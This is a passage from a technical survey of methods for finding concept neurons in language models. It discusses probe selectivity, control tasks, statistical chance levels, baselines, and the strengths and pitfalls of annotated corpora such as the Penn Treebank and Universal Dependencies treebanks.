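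*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) defines selectivity differently. It shuffles the labels of whole questions, then divides the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy. With a task accuracy of 90% and a control accuracy of 60%, selectivity is 30 points by the original definition and 0.5 by this one. Shuffling also tests something different, because a probe can't memorise one label per word if the same word gets different random labels in different places. The control score then stays low even for a probe that memorises words easily.

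### Selectivity with fewer neurons

Durrani and colleagues computed selectivity for BERT twice, with all 9,984 neurons and with the smaller sets that their ranking selected (all figures in percent or percentage points):

| Task | Accuracy, all neurons | Selectivity, all neurons | Accuracy, selected | Selectivity, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (400 selected) | 96.0 | 14.5 | 95.9 | 31.7 |
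| Semantic tag (400) | 92.1 | 5.8 | 92.1 | 27.2 |
| Chunk (1,000) | 95.0 | 16.3 | 95.0 | 29.2 |
| CCG supertag (1,500) | 92.2 | 7.3 | 92.4 | 15.1 |

For parts of speech, when the probe used only the 400 selected neurons, accuracy on the random tags fell from about 82% to 64%, while accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the smaller probe memorises less and that their selection works. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. A probe using any 400 neurons can memorise less, so testing the selection requires comparing the selectivity of the chosen neurons with that of 400 random ones.

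A probe on a single neuron has one weight and a threshold, so it can't memorise random tags for thousands of words. But the neuron itself may respond to just one word. If "the" accounts for 60 of the 100 determiners in a dataset, a neuron that fires only on "the" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. A control task won't reveal this, because the probe hasn't memorised anything, but computing recall separately for each word type will show a recall of 1 for "the" and 0 for every other determiner.

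### A good probe with a bad ranking

A probe's score on the top-ranked neurons depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. When Antverg and Belinkov paired rankings with other methods' classifiers, a strong classifier with a bad ranking often beat a weaker one with a good ranking.

The Gaussian classifier did better than the linear one on some data, but worse on other data because the activations didn't follow the bell-shaped distributions it assumes. In those cases, it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

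Memorising explains part of the Gaussian classifier's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear classifier for every language, attribute, layer and ranking. The tests it won with poor rankings included most of the part-of-speech tests. This is consistent with memorising, because pronouns, determiners and other function words are few and frequent, so learning them one by one helps.

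The Gaussian ranking still has some merit, because with small sets of neurons even the linear classifier did better with it than with its own ranking. The linear classifier's own ranking became better only as the sets grew. Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would not have shown this. A fairer comparison tests every ranking with the same classifier, preferably a selective one, and includes a random ranking.

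Durrani and colleagues also tested the ranking without retraining the classifier, by setting all but 20% of the BERT neurons to zero. Accuracy on parts of speech was 90% with the top neurons, 28% with random ones and 17% with the lowest-ranked ones. Much of this gap comes from how the test was set up, so it supports the ranking less strongly than its size suggests. The ranking orders neurons by the classifier's weights, so removing the top neurons removes the inputs the classifier relies on most. Durrani and colleagues also chose the penalties partly to make the gap between top and bottom neurons large.

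Fan and colleagues retrained the classifier for each set of neurons. These are some of their accuracies for BERT parts of speech, averaged over tags and layers:

| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with L2 penalty | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Linear probe with L1 penalty | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Mean difference | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Random choice | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

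Each tag had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Random neurons scored much closer to the best method than to guessing. They trailed the best method by 14 points with 30 neurons but only 6 with 100, so rankings are easier to tell apart with fewer neurons.

Because of these problems, Fan and colleagues suggest judging a method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of other methods. The average overlap was 0.27 for the mean difference, 0.09 for the Gaussian method and 0.02 for a random choice. Comparing methods this way avoids using a classifier, but they acknowledge that a correct method can score low if the other methods resemble one another. Agreement also can't reveal a fault in the dataset. If most of the determiners are "the", every method will tend to rank neurons for "the" highly.

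### Objections to selectivity

Some researchers doubt that memorising words is a fault. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that knowing a language includes knowing its words. They treat probing as estimating how much information the activations hold about a label. Because a weaker probe would only give a worse estimate, they argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

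This argument is good when the question is whether a model's activations contain some information, but it is weaker for ranking neurons. A more powerful probe may extract more information while spreading its weights over neurons that only identify words, and a search for a determiner neuron has to distinguish it from those.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it one tag everywhere. The best solution is then a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the commonest tag for a new word. If a share $u$ of the test tokens are new words, and the commonest tag covers a share $m$ of those, the table's accuracy is

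$$1 - u(1-m)$$

With 3% new words and a most common tag that covers 15% of them, a probe that memorised the tag of every other word and guessed the most common tag for the new ones would score about 97.5%. The linear probe's 71% on random tags is therefore far from complete memorisation.

A control score also doesn't depend on the probe alone, because the activations themselves identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison and so ranked it worst, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the problem is the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task.

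Selectivity can also be low because of the concept being probed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection (such as past tense) and for its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. They infer that the high accuracy on lexemes in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But selectivity was likely to be low however the models represent lexemes, because a lexeme has only a handful of forms. Predicting it is therefore close to memorising a label for each form, which is what the control task requires.

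Selectivity can be negative. When Hewitt and Liang probed for the word on which each word depends, the correct answer in the random control task was always the word itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. One of their probes did slightly better on this control than on the real task, so its selectivity was –0.7. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same task, because the difficulty of the control then stays the same.

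### Choosing words that are hard to memorise

A control task measures memorising but doesn't prevent it. Dataset design can make memorising less useful, but each method excludes some concepts or words from the study.

The simplest precaution is to require a minimum number of word types for each label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped any attribute value with fewer than 100 word types in the training, validation or test data. Antverg and Belinkov applied the same threshold and found that it made memorising harder.

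The threshold mostly removed function words. Portuguese marks definiteness only on its few articles, so the whole attribute disappeared. The Spanish future tense also fell below the threshold, probably because it is rare in the treebank's kind of text. A researcher who applies this rule can't study determiners, question adverbs or months, although some of the most concentrated sets of neurons in the literature were found for such closed classes.

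*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same set-up but dropped only values that occurred fewer than 20 times. This keeps more of the rare forms, but a label that belongs to a single frequent word could pass this filter.

Even with a minimum of 100 word types, one word can supply half the examples. Allowing at most, say, 20 tokens of each type prevents this, but the dataset then no longer reflects how often words occur, so measuring a neuron's precision in ordinary text requires a separate, uncapped sample.

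A stricter approach is to allow no word type to appear in both the training and test data. Memorising words then doesn't help the probe, and its accuracy on a control task should fall to the level of guessing. Separating lemmas, the dictionary forms of words, is better still. Otherwise, a probe for verbs trained on "walks" can succeed on "walked" by recognising "walk".

This takes a lot of text if the researcher also wants to keep the training and test documents separate. Suppose 80% of the documents and 80% of the lemmas go to training. The training set can include only training lemmas in training documents, which make up about 64% of the tokens. The test set gets about 4%, and the other 32% go unused. A very common lemma such as "be" can also dominate whichever set it falls into, so the limit on tokens per type is useful here too.

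Separating lemmas between the training and test sets rules out probing for labels that belong to one or two words, or for lexemes themselves, since the probe can't predict a label it has never seen. With determiners, the test measures whether a probe trained on, say, "the" and "this" recognises "a" and "those". Because there are so few determiners, the result depends heavily on which ones are in each set.

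Testing on new lemmas also doesn't rule out neurons that only detect a shared ending. A neuron that detects the letters "ed" works as well on "jumped" as on "walked". Putting irregular verbs such as "took" and "went" in the test set would show that it doesn't detect the past tense in general.

Ambiguous words offer the tightest control. The verb "cut" is in the past tense in "Yesterday they cut the grass" and in the present in "Every week they cut the grass". If each word occurs equally often under both labels, memorising one label per word gives exactly 50% accuracy, so a better score has to come from context. For a left-to-right model, the context that determines the label has to come before the word, as it does in these two sentences.

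Restricting a dataset to ambiguous words excludes most words. For English tense, it leaves a small group of verbs like "cut", "put" and "hit", which have no past-tense ending. A neuron that tracks tense only through endings would fail completely on them. It therefore seems best to search for neurons using a broad set of words and report separate scores for unseen lemmas and for ambiguous words.

### How many examples rule out chance

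A search through many neurons will find some that match the labels by luck. For a neuron with no real link to the concept, the correlation between activation and label in $n$ independent examples is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. The largest of $d$ such correlations is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}}$$

if the neurons are independent of each other. The table gives this value for a single BERT layer, for all of BERT's layers together, and for the MLP neurons of Pythia 6.9B:

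| Neurons searched | 200 examples | 2,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 9,984 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 524,288 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With 200 examples, a neuron that has nothing to do with the concept can reach a correlation of 0.36 by chance and be mistaken for a real match. If half the examples are positive and the activations are roughly bell-shaped, such a neuron would classify about 65% of the examples correctly. Searching almost 700 times as many neurons raises the highest correlation expected by chance by only about 40%, whereas using 100 times as many examples cuts it to a tenth. The number of examples therefore matters more than the number of neurons searched, even for a very large model.

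The formula assumes plenty of both positive and negative examples. If only 20 of 20,000 examples are positive, the average over those 20 is unreliable however many negatives there are. The best of 524,288 unrelated neurons could then show a mean difference of more than one standard deviation. With 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, that difference would be about 0.07 standard deviations.

Tokens from one text also aren't independent. Fifty occurrences of "the" provide much less evidence than fifty different words, and a novel in the past tense repeats its topic and style as well as its tense. If the examples come in groups of $m$, the effective number is roughly

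$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_a\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_a$ measures how alike the activations are within a group and $\rho_y$ does the same for the labels (0 means no more alike than in different groups, and 1 means identical).

Suppose 20,000 tokens consist of 500 word types with 40 occurrences each. If the word fixes the label ($\rho_y = 1$) and $\rho_a$ is 0.5, the tokens are equivalent to about 980 independent examples, and the chance level for 524,288 neurons is 0.16 rather than 0.04. With 5,000 types and four occurrences of each, they are equivalent to 8,000 independent examples, and the chance level is 0.06. Using more word types therefore reduces chance matches as well as memorising.

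This also helps with a trade-off in the size of the training set. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more selective when trained on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of about 40,000, because the probes needed less data to learn the general pattern than to learn the word list. But a smaller set produces more chance matches. Repeating each word less often while keeping the same number of examples gives the probe less to memorise, with fewer chance matches than a smaller set would produce.

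The best protection against chance is to test the top neurons on new documents. If a researcher tests the top 20 neurons from the search on 2,000 new, independent examples, luck alone would give the best of them a correlation of only about 0.05. The researcher has to choose the neurons before looking at the test data, because choosing them afterwards would again favour chance matches.

Researchers can also repeat the entire search with random labels for the word types, recording the best neuron's score each time. A hundred runs show what scores chance can produce on this set of words. The spread of these scores matters as well as their average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared controls with random labels and controls with random directions in the activations, and found that they differed more in spread than in average. It therefore divides each result by the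 spread of its control. For example, a score of 0.80 against a control average of 0.60 is four standard deviations above it if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 1.3 if it is 0.15.

Two neuron rankings can also overlap by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculated that two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share 13 on average, and three such lists share 1.7. With the mean-difference method, the top-100 lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, far more than chance predicts. The expected overlap between two random lists of $k$ neurons out of $d$ is $k^2/d$. For lists of 100 in a model with 524,288 neurons, this is 0.02, so even a few shared neurons would be notable.

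Comparing two probes or rankings also requires enough test data. Fan and colleagues dropped tags with fewer than 200 examples and used 15% of the data for testing. A tag with 200 positives and 200 negatives would leave 60 test items, so an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Averages over many tags are much steadier, but results for a single rare tag could easily be noise.

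In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose running a small pilot to estimate how many more examples are needed to distinguish two set-ups. By standard formulas, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between accuracies of 90% and 92% requires about 3,200 independent test items for each set-up. Testing both set-ups on the same items usually reduces this number, and repeated words increase it.

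### Baselines to include with the dataset

Dataset builders can compute several baselines once and publish them with the dataset, so that later users don't have to guess what a good score is.

The simplest baseline is to always predict the majority class. It fully accounts for the 65% accuracy that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got on Latin, where they estimated that the probe extracted roughly no information. Papers should report this baseline for every label and split, because filtering out rare words or values changes it.

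A word-only baseline gives each known word its most common label from the training data. Pimentel and colleagues ran a more elaborate version, with probes that were given each word without its sentence. For English parts of speech, the word alone removed 82% of the uncertainty about the tag, compared with 89% for fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, and 94% for multilingual BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages tested, so a high score on parts of speech is weak evidence that a model uses context.

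Feng and colleagues tested the same thing from inside the model by feeding it the probed word without its sentence. In their first task, accuracy at the word itself remained high, so the sentence wasn't necessary. Comparing a neuron's activations with and without the sentence would show whether it responds to the word or to its use in context.

Any claim about a ranking of neurons needs a comparison with random neurons. A single random set may be unusually good or bad, so it makes sense to draw many sets of each size and report their range. Each random set needs the same number of neurons as the set it is compared with, because larger random sets score higher.

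An untrained model shows how much a probe can achieve without anything the model learned from text. Hewitt and Liang used a partly untrained version of ELMo, which kept the trained word vectors but combined them with random weights. With a linear probe, the results for parts of speech were:

| Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
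| Second trained layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained layer, but its higher selectivity suggests that the probe relied less on word identity there. The untrained layer's accuracy was high partly because random weights preserve much of the information that identifies a word. The gap was wider for predicting which word another word depends on, with 79.9% for the untrained layer and 89.7% for the first trained layer. If an untrained model scores within a percentage point of the trained one on a dataset, that dataset can show little of what training added, whichever neurons the search selects.

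## Hand-annotated corpora compared

Most hand-made labels in neuron research come from six collections of text: the Penn Treebank, CCGbank, the CoNLL-2000 chunking data, OntoNotes, the Parallel Meaning Bank and Universal Dependencies. The first four overlap. Probing studies that use the Penn Treebank mostly use its Wall Street Journal articles. CCGbank and the CoNLL-2000 data add new labels to the same articles, and OntoNotes includes many of them too. A finding that holds on all four may therefore still apply only to Wall Street Journal text.

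### The Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank project ran from 1989 to 1996 and produced seven million words of part-of-speech-tagged text and three million words of parsed text, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC May 2022 Newsletter*. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, who helped build it, list IBM computer manuals, nursing notes and telephone conversations among its sources. In probing studies, however, "Penn Treebank" usually refers only to the newspaper part. *Treebank-3* (Marcus, 1999) contains a million words of Wall Street Journal text from 1989 and a tagged version of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. The Wall Street Journal text consists of 2,499 stories selected from 98,732, according to Princeton University.

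The corpus is all English and is labeled with parts of speech and phrase trees. Annotators made the labels by correcting a program's output, and their conventions changed over the years. In 2015 the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes the corpus, published a revised edition, *English News Text Treebank* (Bies, Mott and Warner, 2015). It has 1,203,648 tokens in 49,191 sentences and combines automatic and manual changes. These changes cover the division into words, the part-of-speech tags and the trees, according to the edition's 2015 entry in ISLRN, a registry of language resources.

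Researchers outside the Linguistic Data Consortium have to sign its user agreement and usually pay a fee. The consortium has offered free data to students whose adviser or department chair confirms that there is no money for the fee.

Durrani and colleagues studied part-of-speech neurons using 40,322 sentences from the Penn Treebank, about four fifths of the number in the revised edition. Two studies that both name the Penn Treebank may therefore have used noticeably different sets of sentences. Arps and colleagues also used the treebank, replacing words while keeping the sentence structure.

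### Three corpora that reuse its articles

CCGbank covers nearly all of the Wall Street Journal sentences. Julia Hockenmaier and Mark Steedman corrected some of the Penn trees, then used a program to convert the trees into combinatory categorial grammar. Its supertags can therefore contain errors from both the original trees and the conversion. The text is English, and LDC distributes it under its own agreement. The version that Durrani and colleagues used has about 43,400 sentences.

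The CoNLL-2000 data come from a shared task, in which research groups test their systems on the same text. The organisers used a program to convert the Penn trees into chunks. They took four sections of the newspaper text for training and one for testing, about 260,000 English words in all, which is why Durrani and colleagues had so few training sentences for chunking. The data are free to download, but an automatic tagger produced their part-of-speech tags, so the treebank's own tags are better for comparing chunks with parts of speech.

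OntoNotes is broader. Its last release, version 5.0 from 2013, has well over a million words of English, plus Chinese and Arabic. The English text includes news, broadcasts, telephone calls and web pages. Besides phrase trees, it has labels for word senses, names, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Its designers kept the word senses coarse enough for annotators to agree on about 90% of cases. LDC also distributes OntoNotes. Researchers seem to have used it more for probing whole layers than for finding single neurons.

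Overlap between these corpora can make a test unreliable. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's documentation for the revised Penn Treebank, 1,728 of the treebank's 2,312 Wall Street Journal files came from OntoNotes. A researcher who uses OntoNotes to find neurons and then tests them on the Penn Treebank could therefore be reusing the same articles in about three-quarters of those files. To avoid this, researchers can divide the articles into training and test sets once, by file number, and use the same split for every corpus derived from them.

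Shared text also makes it easier to compare a neuron's scores on different concepts. A researcher who wants to know whether a neuron responds to nouns or to the beginnings of noun phrases can use the Penn tags and the CoNLL-2000 chunks to label the same activations in two ways. A difference in score then can't come from a difference in topic or style.

### The Parallel Meaning Bank

The Parallel Meaning Bank is a collection of translated texts of many kinds, including news and short everyday sentences. In 2017, it had more than 11 million words in English, German, Italian and Dutch. Its labels include the semantic tags used in the neuron studies and a full representation of each sentence's meaning.

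A program produced most of the annotation, and people corrected part of it. For the three other languages, the project transfers labels from each English sentence to its translation by matching up the words. The releases separate fully checked documents from partly checked and unchecked ones. A probing study has to report which it used, because a neuron that fits the unchecked tags may reflect the tagging program's biases. The data are free to download. Durrani and colleagues used about 52,800 sentences from the corpus for their semantic-tag neurons.

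### Universal Dependencies

Universal Dependencies (UD) is an open project that collects treebanks in many languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's aim as consistent annotation across languages. Every treebank uses the same 17 parts of speech, a shared list of features such as tense and number, and a shared list of grammatical relations between words.

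Universal Dependencies publishes a new release about every six months. *Download UD treebanks* lists ten treebanks in ten languages for the first release, in January 2015, and 339 treebanks in 186 languages for version 2.17, in November 2025. Version 2.18, from May 2026, has 2,337,062 sentences and 38,181,322 words (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). By late November 2026, one English treebank's page linked to version 2.19, while the project's home page still listed 2.18.

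For English, researchers who probe neurons have mainly used the *English Web Treebank* (EWT). LDC published the original (Bies, Mott and colleagues, 2012), which has 1,174 files divided roughly evenly among blogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and answers to questions. The UD version has 254,820 words in 16,622 sentences. Anyone may use it under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0) if they give credit and release adapted versions under the same licence.

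Label quality varies by type, as Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT* explains. Annotators assigned each word a detailed English part-of-speech tag. A program converted these tags to the 17 universal ones and produced the features, and people corrected some of the results. The page lists the grammatical relations as manual, but according to its description, a program first converted the trees and people then corrected them. Only one annotator labelled most of the relations, so most of the corpus has no second set of labels from which to estimate the error rate.

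Gurnee and colleagues used EWT for parts of speech, grammatical relations and features such as tense. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, Antverg and Belinkov, and Stańczak and colleagues used UD to study several languages.

GUM, a second English treebank, deserves more use than it gets. Students at Georgetown University collect and annotate it as part of a course. It has 256,739 words from 12 genres, including fiction, academic writing, legal text and speech. Annotators assigned its lemmas, relations and detailed tags by hand, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*. Its licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, prohibits commercial use.

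| Corpus | Text | Size | Main labels | Languages | Source of the labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, newspaper part | Wall Street Journal, 1989 | 1.2 million tokens | Parts of speech, phrase trees | English | Program, corrected by hand; revised in 2015 | LDC agreement, usually a fee |
| CCGbank | The same articles | About 43,400 sentences in the neuron study | Supertags | English | Conversion of the Penn trees | LDC agreement |
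| CoNLL-2000 | Some of the same articles | About 260,000 words | Chunks | English | Conversion of the Penn trees | Free |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | News, broadcasts, calls, web | Over a million English words | Trees, senses, names, roles, coreference | English, Chinese, Arabic | Mostly manual | LDC agreement |
| Parallel Meaning Bank | Translated texts of many kinds | Over 11 million words in 2017 | Semantic tags, sentence meanings | English, German, Italian, Dutch | Program, partly corrected | Free |
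| UD 2.18, all treebanks | Differs by treebank | 38.2 million words | Parts of speech, features, relations | 186 in version 2.17 | Differs by treebank | Free; licences differ |
| UD English EWT | Five kinds of web text, before 2012 | 254,820 words | As UD, plus detailed English tags | English | Manual and converted | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| UD English GUM | 12 genres | 256,739 words | As UD, plus detailed English tags | English | Mostly manual | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

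### Newspaper or web

The Wall Street Journal articles went through editors, so they have few spelling mistakes and a fairly uniform style. This makes it easier to see what a neuron responds to, but it also limits the range of language. Newspaper articles rarely address the reader or give orders, so they provide few examples of imperatives. They also report speech so often that many of their past-tense examples are the word "said".

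In EWT, "I" and "you" are among the most common pronouns, and imperatives such as "let", "go" and "see" are easy to find. The text is also probably closer to what language models train on than a newspaper from 1989 is. But it is noisy, with spellings such as "recieved", "definately" and "sooooo", and "of" appears as a form of the auxiliary "have", as in "could of".

Misspellings complicate tests of neurons because the annotators labelled the word that the writer meant. EWT's past-tense auxiliaries include "where", written for "were". A past-tense neuron that doesn't fire on this "where" counts as missing a case, even though the model received a different word. EWT marks misspellings with the feature Typo, so researchers can leave them out of the main test and score them separately to see whether the neuron responds to the spelling or to the intended word.

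GUM seems a better single choice for testing than a news or web corpus, unless the question is specifically about one of those genres. It is as large as EWT and covers more kinds of writing, which makes it easier to identify a neuron that responds to a genre. Searching for neurons with EWT and testing them on GUM is better still.

### Fine labels need many examples

Penn-style tags separate past-tense verbs from past participles, while the UD feature Tense=Past covers both. Its examples on the EWT page include "said" and "took" but also the participles "attached" and "based". A neuron that fires only on true past-tense forms would miss many of the words with this label. Researchers can isolate those forms by combining Tense=Past with the feature for finite verbs, or by using EWT's detailed tags. The detailed tags follow the Penn scheme, so a researcher who wants Penn tags may not have to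 pay for Penn text.

The plural feature is also broader than it sounds. In the current EWT, it applies to nouns, pronouns, determiners and verbs, so "dogs", "they", "these" and "are" can all have it. By contrast, the feminine gender feature applies to only four English words: "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". Gurnee and colleagues included both features in their search. In English, a neuron that responds to those four pronouns is indistinguishable from a neuron for grammatical gender.

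A small corpus limits how finely a researcher can divide labels. A construction that occurs once in every 1,000 words would have about 255 examples in EWT and about 1,200 in the newspaper part of the Penn Treebank. A test set made from a fifth of EWT would contain about 51.

The figures on the EWT page add up to about 12,900 subjects and 11,200 direct objects that are nouns or pronouns depending on a verb, but only 716 indirect objects, such as "me" in "give me the keys". Of the indirect objects, 594 (83%) are pronouns, compared with 24% of the direct objects. A neuron that responds to "me", "you" and "him" could therefore be mistaken for an indirect-object neuron. Testing it on the 122 nouns would reveal the mistake, but a test set with a fifth of them would have only about 24. Gurnee and colleagues' list of probed relations doesn't include indirect objects.

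GUM would roughly double the number of examples. OntoNotes and the Penn Treebank would add more, but their trees mark grammatical relations differently, so someone would have to convert them first.

Covering many languages makes the shortage worse, because UD's 38 million words are spread very unevenly among them. The Chechen treebank has 3,160 tokens and one for Swiss German dialects has 100 sentences, according to Universal Dependencies. Treebanks of this size can be used to check whether a neuron found using other data behaves as expected, but they are much too small to use in searching for neurons.

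### Free and licensed text

The LDC licence is a minor obstacle for a team that can pay the fee, but it matters more when the team publishes its data. A neuron study is easiest to check if the team releases the sentences along with the activations, and LDC's agreement restricts passing on the text. The team can instead publish file numbers, word positions and labels, so that anyone with a licence can rebuild the dataset. A team that uses EWT can publish everything under EWT's licence.

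Free treebanks also have licence conditions, which differ within UD. EWT allows commercial use, but GUM doesn't. The English treebank in a set of parallel translations uses an older licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English PUD*. The terms of EWT and GUM don't allow researchers to combine them into one adapted dataset under a single licence, but researchers can keep them as separate files, each with its own licence.

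### What annotation errors do to a neuron's score

Suppose a neuron fires on every true example of a concept and on nothing else, but annotators mislabelled a share $e$ of all words at random. If the concept makes up a share $\pi$ of the words, the neuron's precision appears to be $1-e$, and its recall appears to be

$$\frac{\pi(1-e)}{\pi(1-e)+(1-\pi)e}$$

Labelling errors can make a neuron that detects a concept perfectly look as if it misses most examples. If each word has a 3% chance of being mislabelled and the concept covers 20% of the words, the neuron's measured precision is 97% and its recall is 89%. If the concept covers only 1% of the words, precision stays at 97% but recall drops to 25%, because most of the words labelled as examples are mistakes. High precision with low recall normally suggests that a neuron responds to something narrower than the labelled concept, but in this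 case the low recall is caused by the labelling errors.

Real errors cluster where categories are hard to tell apart, such as participles and adjectives ("a broken window") or prepositions and adverbs, rather than occurring at random. A rare label with clear members, such as interjection, is therefore affected much less than the formula suggests, since annotators don't give that tag to words like "the". The hard cases are also where neuron activations tend not to match the labels. The passive-verb neuron, for example, fired on some participles that modify nouns. Before concluding that such a neuron has unusual boundaries, it makes sense to read about 50 of its apparent errors and count how many are errors in the treebank.

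Consistent errors can be worse than random ones. If a conversion program always mislabels a certain construction, a probe can learn the same mistake and still score high. Testing on held-out text doesn't reveal the error because the same program labelled that text.

Revised editions make it easy to check whether a neuron's score depends on disputed labels. The 2015 revision covers the same articles as the older Penn Treebank, and the maintainers of EWT have corrected it substantially over the years. A researcher can list the words whose labels changed between two editions and compute the neuron's score with each set of labels. If the score moves by several points, it depends on the disputed labels. The comparison misses errors that nobody has corrected, and some changes reflect a new annotation policy rather than a mistake.

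### From Universal Dependencies to UniMorph

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to search for the same kinds of attributes in 36 languages. They started from UD version 2.1, which has 102 treebanks in 60 languages, and kept only the main treebank for each language they used. They then converted the treebanks' features to UniMorph, a scheme that describes word forms with one set of attributes for all languages. UD supplies the sentences needed to give a model the words in context, since UniMorph's own data are mostly tables of isolated word forms.

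For the English verb "has", the process works as follows:

1. UD labels the word as third person, singular, present tense, indicative and finite.
2. A mapping by McCarthy and colleagues (2018) translates these features into UniMorph's, including PERSON=3, NUMBER=SG and TENSE=PRS.
3. Each attribute becomes a separate task, so "has" is an example of SG in the search for number neurons and of PRS in the search for tense neurons.
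4. UD's training text trains the probe, its validation text selects the neurons, and its test text provides the final score.

The treebanks had 419,943 sentences in total, and the researchers removed four that were too long for BERT. They also dropped attribute values with too few word types.

The mapping makes label names uniform, but it can't add distinctions that annotators didn't make or ensure that different annotators applied a label to the same words. For example, Universal Dependencies' *UD for English* warns that the English treebanks sometimes differ in their labels because different teams created them at different times, often with different conversion tools.

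The example lists for EWT and GUM contain two such differences. GUM marks "you" as singular or plural, while EWT apparently gives it no number, since this very common word is missing from both its singular and plural examples. "What" is one of the most common accusative pronouns in GUM but doesn't appear among EWT's examples, which include much rarer words such as "itself". The two pages may describe different releases, so the project may since have removed some of these differences. But a neuron for grammatical number found in one treebank could lose accuracy in the other because of "you" alone.

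The same label can cover very different words in different languages. In English, nominative and accusative apply only to pronouns, so a search for case neurons is partly a search for neurons that separate "he" from "him". Finnish marks case on every noun. Finding no shared case neurons between the two languages would therefore be weak evidence that the model represents case differently in each.

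The treebanks also differ in their source texts. The Afrikaans treebank consists of government documents, one of the Ancient Greek treebanks combines the New Testament with Herodotus, and the Basque one is an automatic conversion of mainly literary and journalistic texts. If neurons for tense differ between Afrikaans and Ancient Greek, the cause could be grammar, subject matter or the annotators' decisions.

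UD's parallel treebanks (PUD) remove much of the difference in subject matter, because they contain the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences in many languages. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues left them out by keeping only main treebanks. This makes sense when searching for neurons, since 1,000 sentences are too few, but PUD would be a good test of the neurons found. If a number neuron fires on the plural nouns in both the English sentences and their Spanish translations, the match is hard to explain by topic. However, translated sentences can be slightly unnatural, and the annotators could still have followed different conventions.

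### When the model has already trained on the text

Published corpora often end up in the training data of language models. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes emails from the energy company Enron. The EWT page lists Enron email addresses and file names such as "enrongss.xls" among the words in the treebank, so the models very likely trained on some of the sentences used to probe them.

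Charging for a corpus doesn't keep its text out of training data. For example, the CoNLL-2000 files contain Wall Street Journal articles and have been free to download for more than two decades.

Overlap with the model's training data does little harm in many neuron searches. The sentences in ordinary web text come without labels, and the model trained on the positive and negative examples alike. If a neuron fires on the verbs of a familiar email and not on its nouns, familiarity can't explain the difference. A recent model may also have trained on the labels, since UD develops its treebanks in public repositories. This would matter much more if a researcher asked the model to write the labels than if a probe read its activations on an ordinary sentence.

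Overlap between a corpus and a model's training data undermines claims about how neurons respond to new text. A neuron may separate verbs from nouns more sharply in sentences that the model has partly memorised, and testing on a held-out fifth of the same treebank won't detect this because the model may have trained on that fifth too. Overlap is also a problem for concepts related to surprise, such as grammatical errors or unexpected words, because a strange sentence is no longer surprising if the model can predict it word for word. It also affects comparisons between models, since one may have trained on the corpus and another not.

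A simple check with EWT is to compute the neuron's score separately for emails, reviews, blogs, newsgroups and answers. If the score is equally high for all five, memorised Enron emails are unlikely to explain it. A lower score outside the emails is harder to interpret because the genres also differ in style.

When developers publish the training data, researchers can search it for the treebank's sentences and separately score any they find. They can do this for the Pile and for OLMo 2, a family of open models. A study by Hiroshi Matsuda and Masayuki Asahara in *Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies (UDW 2026)* (Çöltekin and Dobrovoljc, 2026) follows OLMo 2's syntactic abilities through 24 stages of training in 33 UD languages. Matsuda and Asahara fine-tuned the model to parse sentences and didn't look at single neurons, but a neuron study could use the same stages to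 compare activations on a sentence before and after the model trained on it.

For models with secret training data, the most reliable test uses text written after the model's training ended. GUM is useful here because students add new documents to it, but researchers have to check when each document was written, since a text new to GUM may have been online for years.

### When a paper names the wrong corpus

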